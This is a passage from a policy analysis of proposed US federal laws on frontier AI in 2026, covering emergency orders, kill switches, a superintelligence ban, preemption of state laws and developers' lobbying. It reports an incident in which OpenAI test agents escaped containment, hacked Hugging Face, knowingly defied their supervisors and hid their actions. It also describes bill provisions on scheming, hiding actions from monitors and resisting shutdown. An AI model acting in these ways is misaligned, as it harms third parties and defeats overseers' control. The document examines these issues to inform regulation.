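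The bill offers much less protection against a hasty first order. Except on constitutional grounds, a court could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The government's restrictions lasted 18 days for Anthropic and 13 for OpenAI, so under the bill both could have ended before a judge reviewed the facts. A hearing might have helped, but the Secretary who issued the order would also decide the outcome of the hearing. If the danger is real, it's reasonable to prevent a lawsuit from delaying an order by weeks. Still, a developer could lose up to 45 days of sales because of a mistaken order.

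How often the Secretary could use this power depends on the meaning of "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a model that already poses a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe, even if nobody expects the catastrophe soon. A developer that disclosed such a risk in its transparency report might therefore give the Secretary grounds for an order against it. A court might instead apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and require the danger to be close at hand.

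Fathom seems to assume the ordinary meaning. It wants the government to have tools for making companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This is probably the best criticism of the bill's enforcement. An IVO could report for years that a company's safeguards were inadequate, and officials would have few options between requesting another assessment and ordering a complete stop.

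### The limit on other federal powers

The emergency order would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on those grounds would be unenforceable, and the developer could go straight to court. This clause would help developers considerably because the government could not easily improvise as it did in June.

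The clause might not have stopped Commerce's order against Anthropic, however. The clause applies only if officials act at least in substantial part because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could say that the concern was espionage. A Secretary with a vague worry about national security could therefore still try an export control, even though one with strong evidence of a coming disaster would have to follow the bill's procedure.

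The clause would also do little about informal pressure. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the White House's request. That request was already unenforceable, so a clause making it unenforceable would not have made a difference.

### A worked example

Suppose a company uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations in a model's first training run and 0.4 × 10^26 in later reinforcement learning. The bill counts both:

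0.8 × 10^26 + 0.4 × 10^26 = 1.2 × 10^26

This is above 10^26, so the model is a frontier model, although the first run alone would not have made it one.

Over the past 36 months the company had $3 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on AI. It meets both thresholds for the middle tier ($50 million and $1 billion) and neither for the top tier ($5 billion and $10 billion). It therefore needs a framework, a yearly audit, registration and regular reports on internal use, as well as transparency and incident reports, but not an IVO.

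Now suppose the company releases the model and publishes its transparency report 30 days late. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation:

30 × $1 million = $30 million

If the company instead defied an emergency order for 30 days, the daily maximum would be $10 million:

30 × $10 million = $300 million

Its revenue averages $1 billion a year, so these penalties equal 3% and 30% of its annual revenue. Because the ordinary penalty accrues daily, it is much heavier than California's, which is capped at $1 million per violation. Anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order could also go to prison for up to 10 years. The penalty for failing to register is much lower, at $10,000 a day, or $300,000 for 30 days.

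A second company has spent $2 billion on AI in 36 months, twice the minimum for the middle tier, but has only $40 million in revenue. The bill requires a company to meet both the spending and revenue thresholds, so this one stays in the lowest tier until its revenue exceeds $50 million. It needs no framework, audit or registration. If it never releases its model, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report either.

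This gap could matter if a laboratory with rich investors spent billions on a model, sold almost nothing, and used the model in-house to build better ones. The bill would require the laboratory to report incidents, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order against it, but officials might know too little about the laboratory to see the need for an order. The gap would close if meeting the spending test were enough by itself, though a few very well-funded start-ups would then have more paperwork.

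### What would happen to state laws

The July bill narrowed preemption. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and enforce general consumer and privacy laws. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, now supports the bill because of this change, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft but still wanted improvements.

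The July version is worse for the states in one respect, because its preemption has no end date, while the June draft's would have ended after three years. The word "new" is also ambiguous. A state could argue that a law passed before the federal one imposes nothing new, although Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

On a plain reading, the bill would override California's disclosure law but let the state revive SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, because that ban does not require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Developers would surely dispute this, and they could point to another clause, which protects state laws on the use of AI only if those laws impose no duties on developers about release.

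State attorneys general could ask to receive developers' incident reports and could sue over breaches of the federal disclosure and verification rules, so a company could face a lawsuit even if a friendly administration in Washington ignored its violations. If the federal attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait.

The AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still objects to preemption. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The July bill dropped the June draft's section against retaliation. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could report incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary, but reporting an incident is not the same as reporting that an employer ignored its framework. California's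 whistleblower rules would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas.

The sponsors' best argument is that the bill could become law. Subramanyam called it "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could pass the current Congress and get the president's signature. Representative Scott Peters, another Democratic sponsor, said that researchers and civil society groups had improved the draft, as the sponsors had hoped when they released it. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who did not sponsor the bill, noted that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. A Los Angeles Times columnist wrote in *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) that the bill might not entirely satisfy either side but was the strongest federal proposal so far.

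### Trahan's November revision

The Democratic victory in November changed what Trahan could hope to pass. On 19 November she published a summary of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal law. The table compares the three versions.

| | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Those that specifically regulate model development, for three years | New duties on developers in three areas, with no end date | Only those less protective than the federal law |
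| Incidents to report | Access to or theft of weights, loss of control, failure of safeguards | Access to or theft of weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception by models | A wider list than in July |
| Orders to developers | No section on emergency orders | Emergency orders | Corrective orders as well |
| Support from the two lead sponsors | Both | Both | Trahan only |

Corrective orders could address Fathom's criticism if they let officials require a fix before a risk became imminent. The wider list of incidents may restore some of what the July bill removed. The June draft had included any failure of a model's risk controls, which might have required a report for every successful jailbreak. A sensible list would probably fall between the June and July versions.

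Lau and colleagues, summarising Politico's reporting, write that the revision would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to develop its own successors largely without people (recursive self-improvement). This concerns internal use more than release, since a company could do such work for months before the public saw a new model. The July bill has no specific rule about recursive self-improvement.

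Obernolte had not endorsed the changes by 1 December, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. She could probably find enough votes in a Democratic House. In the Senate she would need Republican votes, and many Republicans would find it easier to support a bill that Obernolte sponsored. He has reason to hesitate, since he and the other sponsors presented the July bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and a floor would leave the stricter state rules in place.

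Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said that he would reject a bill that stops states from going further. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that he is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would also set a federal minimum that states could exceed. By then Trahan had published a summary of her revision but not the text, so outsiders could not check what would make a state law count as more protective.

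## Bills that would let the government forbid or stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Five other proposals would let officials act on different grounds, or would forbid some models. Three are bills introduced in Congress: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The other two are a draft that senators were negotiating in September 2026 and an outline of a SAFE AI Act from November. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of them, and the three bills lapse in early January.

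### Testing as a condition of release

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who wrote the 2023 outline for a licensing law, introduced a milder bill on 29 September 2025. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Department would set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment, and nobody could deploy a covered system without taking part. Developers would also have to give the department any material it needed for the programme, which could include source code, training data and model weights. Publishing a model's weights would count as deployment.

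Unlike a licensing scheme, the bill sets no standard that a system must meet. The department would test how likely a system was to cause an "adverse AI incident" and give the developer a formal report. A developer that had cooperated fully could release its model the day after receiving a terrible report. A developer that refused to cooperate, for example by releasing a model while staying out of the programme, would owe at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

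The bill doesn't specify when a developer has done enough to count as participating. If the department had a six-month queue for tests, a developer might argue that it only had to sign up. Officials might insist that it wait for the result, which could delay a release indefinitely.

The list of adverse incidents is also very broad. It includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", where a system deceives the people who designed or operate it. It also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Testers can check whether a model hides its abilities, but it's hard to see how a classified test would measure its effect on wages.

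Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have intended the programme mainly to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. Officials would also prepare options, which could include nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields). The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

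Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding. It also calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme", because developers would face a penalty for withholding information even though the department would have no formal power to regulate them. A broader draft from the office of Sen. Blackburn, another Republican, includes a section on the same testing programme.

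### An order to shut a model down

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Lieu and Moran, deals with models that companies already sell. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users or shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

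*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the power covers systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary can use the power only after an incident has happened. If a test showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the Secretary could not use it to stop the model's release.

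Once a model is in use, however, the threshold is fairly low. Unintended conduct by a system would count if it killed 10 people or did $100 million of economic damage, well below the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act. Some covered incidents require no harm, such as a system interfering with a lawful shutdown order or hiding an action from the software that monitors it. A model that hid a shortcut in its coding work might technically qualify, although shutting it down for that would be disproportionate.

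A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the bill sets no expiration date for orders. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, twice the daily maximum in the FRONTIER Act.

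The bill would probably not cover a developer that only publishes weights, because it applies to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar. The Secretary could extend it to such developers by rule, but a shutdown order would still not affect downloaded copies.

### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar want to forbid superintelligence before anyone builds it. Their one-page summary from early September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. They had narrowed the definition by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. Their announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across "most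 domains", or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

The change matters because someone could argue that the best models of 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks. The newer wording makes that harder to argue, but it leaves unclear whether the comparison is with an average adult or with an expert in each domain, which matters to developers because they could face prison.

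The bill would also pause work on other advanced systems, defined as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. A president who disliked the pause could try to shorten it by staffing the department quickly and writing lenient rules. If Congress underfunded the department, the pause could last for years.

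After the pause, the bill would create a licensing system in which a company needs a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Requiring these steps in addition to a charter would close the gap in the 2023 licensing outline.

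Roll Call also reports a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign that the department would watch for. The difference matters because many existing models can write a convincing lie, so a strict ban on the ability to deceive could cover ordinary chatbots. Casar said, however, that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

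People who broke the bans could get up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving a company. Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

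The table compares the three bills.

| | AI Risk Evaluation Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Releasing a model without joining government tests | Selling a model without the means to shut it down; defying an order | Building or releasing superintelligence; other advanced work during the pause |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Computing worth over $100 million, with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the model | Any superintelligence; from 10^25 operations for the pause |
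| Who decides | The Energy Department runs the tests, but nobody approves the model | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Evidence needed to stop a model | The developer's failure to cooperate | An incident that has already happened | None during the pause; afterwards the developer must win approval |
| Main penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $20 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |

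### Two proposals for a blocking power

The Senate negotiators' draft could matter more than any of these bills because John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was writing it with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report of 11 September on the draft's terms. Nobody had published a text by then, and the reported terms came mostly from unnamed Senate aides.

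The draft would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws. Negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have. They also disagreed about who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

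A duty of care resembles the "reasonable care" in California's vetoed SB 1047 and would be just as vague at first. Combining it with a power to block models could help, because other developers would learn more about where the limit lies from each decision to block and each court ruling on such a decision.

The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released as an outline on 19 November 2026, would also let the Secretary of Commerce block releases. Government evaluators would work inside the companies. The standard for blocking a model and the penalties could still change a great deal before anyone introduces a bill.

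Evaluators inside a company could see warning signs during training or internal use, when problems are still fairly easy to fix. They could also give the Secretary a better basis for a decision than a few weeks of tests just before launch. But evaluators who share an office with developers for a year may come to share the developers' views.

Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal, also called the SAFE AI Act, within a wider framework he published in July 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the proposal would set up a NIST-led process for testing and verifying models and ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls. The firm does not mention any power to block a release.

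### The Hugging Face incident and the problem of timing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused harm outside the company during a test, before any release. The test measured how well they could handle a cybersecurity task in a closed environment. More than 1,000 agents escaped the environment and together hacked Hugging Face to find information that would help them complete the task, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In messages to one another, the agents acknowledged that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, and they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI took days to discover the breach. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, puts the delay at nearly two weeks.

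A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to stop the test. For example, the Senate negotiators' draft, as reported, would have let the government block only the model's later release. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have applied earlier, because it requires developers to cooperate once they take steps towards a training run. Under that bill, the Energy Department could have asked OpenAI for details about the model and recommended better containment, but it could not have stopped the test.

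The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents reached the internet. But the bill does not limit "other structured testing" in this way, and OpenAI could have relied on that phrase. The Secretary could update only the bill's definitions of the terms for companies and systems, so could not use that power to remove the testing exclusion.

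The text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. This may explain why the bill fits this breach poorly, although Lieu has since promoted it as a response to such hacks. Testers need an exclusion because they often try to make a model misbehave on purpose. Lieu could limit the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test and doesn't affect outsiders.

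Of the three introduced bills, only the Sanders-Casar bill would clearly restrict development itself. The House bill's emergency order could also cover internal use, but officials would first have to know about the danger. Embedded evaluators, which the SAFE AI Act outline proposes, might have noticed the agents' escape sooner than OpenAI did.

A release rule could still be useful despite the incident, because a model that breaks out of a test might do much more damage once millions of people can give it tasks. But the incident suggests that controls on release need to come with rules on how developers contain their own tests. Those rules would not require giving the government the power to forbid models.

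### Arguments over a power to block

**Error and delay.** Any office that can block dangerous models will sometimes block safe ones. Suppose 1 in 50 frontier models is dangerous enough to block, and the government's tests flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 50 models, the tests would flag an average of 0.9 dangerous ones and 4.9 safe ones, so about five in six blocked models would be safe. If each mistaken block lasted 18 days, as the June restrictions on Anthropic did, developers would lose about 88 days of sales in total.

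Supporters can reply that this is a small loss in exchange for stopping nine in ten of the dangerous models, if "dangerous" means a real chance of mass death. The size of the loss also depends on how quickly officials correct their mistakes. A blocking power with a short time limit delays only the models that officials flag, whereas a licensing rule makes all 50 wait. But customers also lose when a model is held back, including hospitals and utilities that would have used it to find flaws in their own software.

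**Competition with China.** President Trump describes AI as a race and told the United Nations in September that America was leading China "by a lot". If American developers have to stop while Chinese developers continue, the United States might lose its lead and its influence over how other countries use AI. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

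This is a serious objection to the Sanders-Casar pause, which would halt development for an unknown time. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries and to use export controls, but the American pause would start even if China refused to agree. The objection is much weaker against blocking a single release. The developer could keep improving its models in the meantime, and foreign laboratories without access to the blocked model could not copy its abilities by collecting its answers. If Trump is right that the American lead is large, a delay of a month or two would not erase it.

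Opponents could challenge a law that lets the government block a model under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. Courts are especially skeptical of prior restraints, which forbid speech before it is published. If publishing a model's weights counts as speech, courts might strike down a law that lets an official forbid it.

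The government would answer that it was regulating what a model can do, such as attacking a power grid, and not the opinions in its output. The free-speech argument also fits weights poorly, because people can read source code to learn how a program works but learn almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a film censorship board, the Supreme Court accepted advance review only if any restraint before a court ruling was brief, a court ruled promptly and the censor carried the burden of proof. The Kill Switch Act would have trouble meeting that standard, since its orders have no end date and the company has to start the appeal.

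**Due process.** Even if releasing a model isn't speech, a company can object to losing a product before anyone has heard its side. The bills differ widely in the safeguards they offer. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill contains no appeal procedure of its own, although a developer could probably still sue under general administrative law. At the other extreme, a draft that Anthropic showed to lawmakers would require a judge's order before the government could halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

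The usual reply is that a hearing can come afterwards when the danger is urgent. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago could seize rotten poultry from a cold-storage company without a prior hearing, because the company could sue for damages later. But inspectors can usually recognise rotten poultry, while experts may disagree for weeks about whether a jailbreak is dangerous. A prompt hearing after an emergency order, held before someone other than the official who issued it, would answer most of the objection.

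The government may not know enough to use this power well, and CAISI's small budget and unstable leadership add to this concern. The problem could get worse as companies increasingly use AI systems to build new ones. Nat Purser, of the auditing research group AVERI, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

Congress can partly fix the shortage of experts with money, and the Energy Department already runs laboratories experienced in classified nuclear weapons work. Regulators in other industries also rely on companies for much of their information but make the final decision themselves. Casar said that no other industry sets its limits through voluntary promises based on its own tolerance for risk. Still, it seems unwise to create a broad blocking power before hiring the experts to use it. With too few experts, officials would either approve whatever the company recommended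 or block models out of caution.

**Irreversible harm.** Supporters of a strong power to block models argue that the government can correct a mistaken block by letting the developer release the model a month late, but nobody can bring back the victims of an engineered disease or recall weights that people have downloaded. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

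Opponents can answer that this reasoning would justify banning nearly anything, because someone can always imagine an unlikely catastrophe. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster, and Amodei's figure is a personal guess about the whole future of AI, so it is weak evidence about any one model. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a model would help researchers find a treatment sooner, some patients will die during the wait.

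The argument from irreversible harm is strongest for open-weight models and for dangers that tests can demonstrate, such as detailed help with a biological weapon. It supports letting the government stop a particular model on specific evidence of danger more than it supports pausing every system trained with more than 10^25 operations, since people could probably use many of those systems without much risk.

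### The outlook for the 120th Congress

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer be a committee chair. Crowell & Moring reports that Lieu plans to push for the Kill Switch Act. Ro Khanna, a Democrat who co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, reportedly plans another bill that would forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist.

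Democrats will usually need at least four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every member voted. Some Republicans have shown interest, but far fewer than an override would require. Republicans are among the sponsors of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act outline. Moran also co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which has more than two dozen members. In September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

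Democrats also have to decide which committees will handle the bills. A select committee set up for AI could bring the bills together. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule one out. But some Democrats in line to lead existing committees have lobbied against one to keep control over AI bills, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Senator Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the Senate Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports one.

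Whether a select committee handles the bills could affect what passes. The proposals would give power over models to the Department of Energy, Homeland Security or Commerce, or to a new department, and committees tend to favour the departments they oversee. Without a select committee, several chairs could advance rival bills and leave the party leaders to choose. A select committee could settle these differences earlier, but it would need time to hire staff, and incoming chairs who had lost jurisdiction to it might resist its bill.

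Public opinion gives members of Congress a reason to act. In a September poll by AP and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, so support for such a power extends beyond progressives. Purser told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress.

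Trump remains the main obstacle to these bills. He told the United Nations in September that his administration would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He has also called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax and claimed the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports. But his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so he has not always opposed stopping a model. He might accept a law that left such decisions to his officials, but many Democrats would hesitate to pass one without strict criteria and court review.

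## What AI developers ask for and why they lobby

The release rules before Congress would mainly affect a handful of companies, which are lobbying to shape them. The large developers mostly prefer one federal standard to separate state rules. They disagree about whether that standard should be compulsory, what should happen to stricter state laws, and how to treat open-weight models. Some have changed position more than once since 2023.

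### OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which required no licence, and argued in a letter that the federal government should regulate frontier safety. A company can consistently support a national licence and oppose a state bill. But Congress had no licensing bill close to passing, so OpenAI was opposing the only strict rule with a real chance of becoming law.

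In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that AI developers work voluntarily with the government on national security in return for protection from the hundreds of AI bills in the states, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). OpenAI already had a voluntary testing agreement by then, so it was offering little new.

Congress did not grant that relief, and OpenAI turned to the states. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) describes a plan that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI lobbies state legislatures to pass safety laws that the industry can accept, until a "critical mass" of states has them. If enough states adopt nearly the same text, a company gets much of the benefit of a national rule without an act of Congress.

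A company that helps states pass AI laws presumably doesn't want all such laws preempted, though it may well want to preempt those it didn't help write. Tech Oversight, a group critical of the industry, makes the common but oversimplified claim that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the companies pushing for "blanket" preemption of state AI laws.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all welcomed Trump's voluntary review order in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). OpenAI's Chris Lehane said safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request but said such a process should not become permanent.

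On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Seven weeks earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an incident that made it harder to argue for leaving safety to the companies. The call still falls well short of the licensing agency proposed in 2023. A general call for rules also commits a company to little until it supports a particular bill.

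### Anthropic

Anthropic has asked for binding rules more consistently, but it has also tried to limit what officials can do. In July 2024 it wrote to California legislators that SB 1047 should not let the state punish developers before any harm had occurred. It preferred to hold developers liable after a catastrophe, taking into account the quality of their safety plans. Legislators accepted some of its changes, and in August Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he did not fully endorse it.

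In July 2025 Anthropic published *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, which proposed a law that would apply only to the largest developers. They would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a system card for each model, and could not legally lie about following the framework. Anthropic suggested covering developers with around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. On 8 September 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which contains most of these ideas, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

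Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws in 2025 but accepted that a federal transparency standard could eventually replace the state rules. He objected to overriding state laws without putting anything in their place, so Anthropic and OpenAI are closer on preemption than their reputations suggest.

By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic wanted more than transparency. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of November Amodei also proposed mandatory risk assessments and a possible wait before a company uses a powerful model internally.

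An agreement between competing developers to slow down their products raises a legal problem because it can look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. OpenAI has been lobbying for antitrust protection for rival developers that share information, but an agreement to slow down would need much broader protection.

Anthropic is more cautious about giving the government power to stop a model. The draft bill it showed lawmakers would require a judge's order first, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act before any court review. Anthropic's preference is understandable, since Commerce had shut down its best models in June. A safety advocate could fairly reply that waiting for a judge might take too long in the kind of emergency Amodei warns about.

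### Google and Microsoft

In its March 2025 comments on the White House's AI action plan, Google asked for a national framework for frontier models that would override state laws, and for government evaluations focused on national security. It opposed broad disclosure duties that could reveal trade secrets. It also argued that developers should not be responsible for what customers do with their models, because the business deploying a model usually knows more about the risks of that use.

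The last argument works well for ordinary products. If a bank uses a general model to reject loan applications unfairly, the bank is the obvious one to blame. The argument works less well for catastrophic risk, because the developer tests whether a model can help someone make biological weapons and decides which safeguards to build in.

Microsoft made the boldest early request. Its May 2023 policy blueprint, *Governing AI*, proposed licensing the most capable models and the data centres where developers train and run them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing again before the Senate that September. The company later joined CAISI's voluntary testing programme, which involves no licence.

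### Meta and xAI

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg argued that more people can examine an open model for flaws, that customers can adapt it without depending on one supplier, and that openness keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. He also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies could probably steal the weights. He acknowledged that openness serves Meta's own interest. Meta does not depend on selling access to models, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI.

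The argument about scrutiny holds for flaws that outsiders can find and fix, but it is much weaker when the danger is an ability that a criminal can use from a downloaded copy. Zuckerberg became more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". But in August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, another open-weight model, and he called for lower American barriers to open models.

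Meta opposed SB 1047, partly because a developer of open models cannot control what others build from them. In September 2026 Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's voluntary delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can act responsibly by itself, but release rules are meant for companies that don't.

Elon Musk's record is the hardest to summarise. He supported SB 1047 in August 2024, when most of the industry opposed it, and he replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's essay. But his company xAI sued to overturn California's law on training-data disclosure in December 2025 and later joined the Justice Department in challenging Colorado's AI Act. Perhaps he wants rules to prevent catastrophe and dislikes other AI rules. The bills he has opposed would also have burdened xAI immediately, while SB 1047 came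 when xAI was well behind OpenAI.

### What release rules are worth to a developer

Suppose a company earns $60 billion a year, or about $5 billion a month, and a new model would raise its revenue by 10%. A 30-day review would cost it about $500 million rather than the full $5 billion, because it could keep selling its old models. If it could run the review alongside its own final tests and launch only 10 days late, it would lose about $167 million. These losses are much larger than the $1 million fines in California. They also explain why Saif Khan, the former Biden adviser, warned in June that halted releases would soon affect companies' "bottom lines", as PYMNTS reported.

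If every developer has to wait, each loses less, because customers can't move to a rival's newer model in the meantime.

**Predictable launch dates.** A fixed delay can cost a company less than an uncertain one, even if the uncertain one might be shorter. For example, a company might have to reserve extra computing power for a launch at $2 million a day, knowing only that the review will take between 5 and 30 days. If it books from day 5 and the review takes 30 days, it spends $50 million on 25 days of capacity before it can launch. If the review always takes 30 days, it can book from day 30 and pay nothing extra. The cost of uncertainty would be lower if the company could use the computers for other work, but it would also have staff and customers waiting.

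**A single federal rule.** For a company this rich, a strict rule in one large state would matter far more than paperwork, because it could hold up a national launch. If ten states each demanded a separate $2 million audit, the total of $20 million would be 0.03% of its revenue. If ten states each had a 5% chance of passing a rule strict enough to delay a launch in a given year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40%. States influence each other, so the true figure could be quite different, but preemption would eliminate this risk.

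Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that causes $100 billion of damage. If the developer were liable for all of it, its expected cost would be $100 million a year. A law that treated compliance with federal standards as proof of reasonable care could remove most of that cost. This would be worth a lot to the developer even if the standards did nothing to reduce the chance of an attack.

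A developer that tests its models for an extra month before release loses sales to a competitor that doesn't. A law that makes both wait removes that disadvantage. Anthropic, which advertises its caution, therefore gains from such a rule. Its safety arguments may still be right, since a company can want a rule both because it is good for the public and because it slows down competitors.

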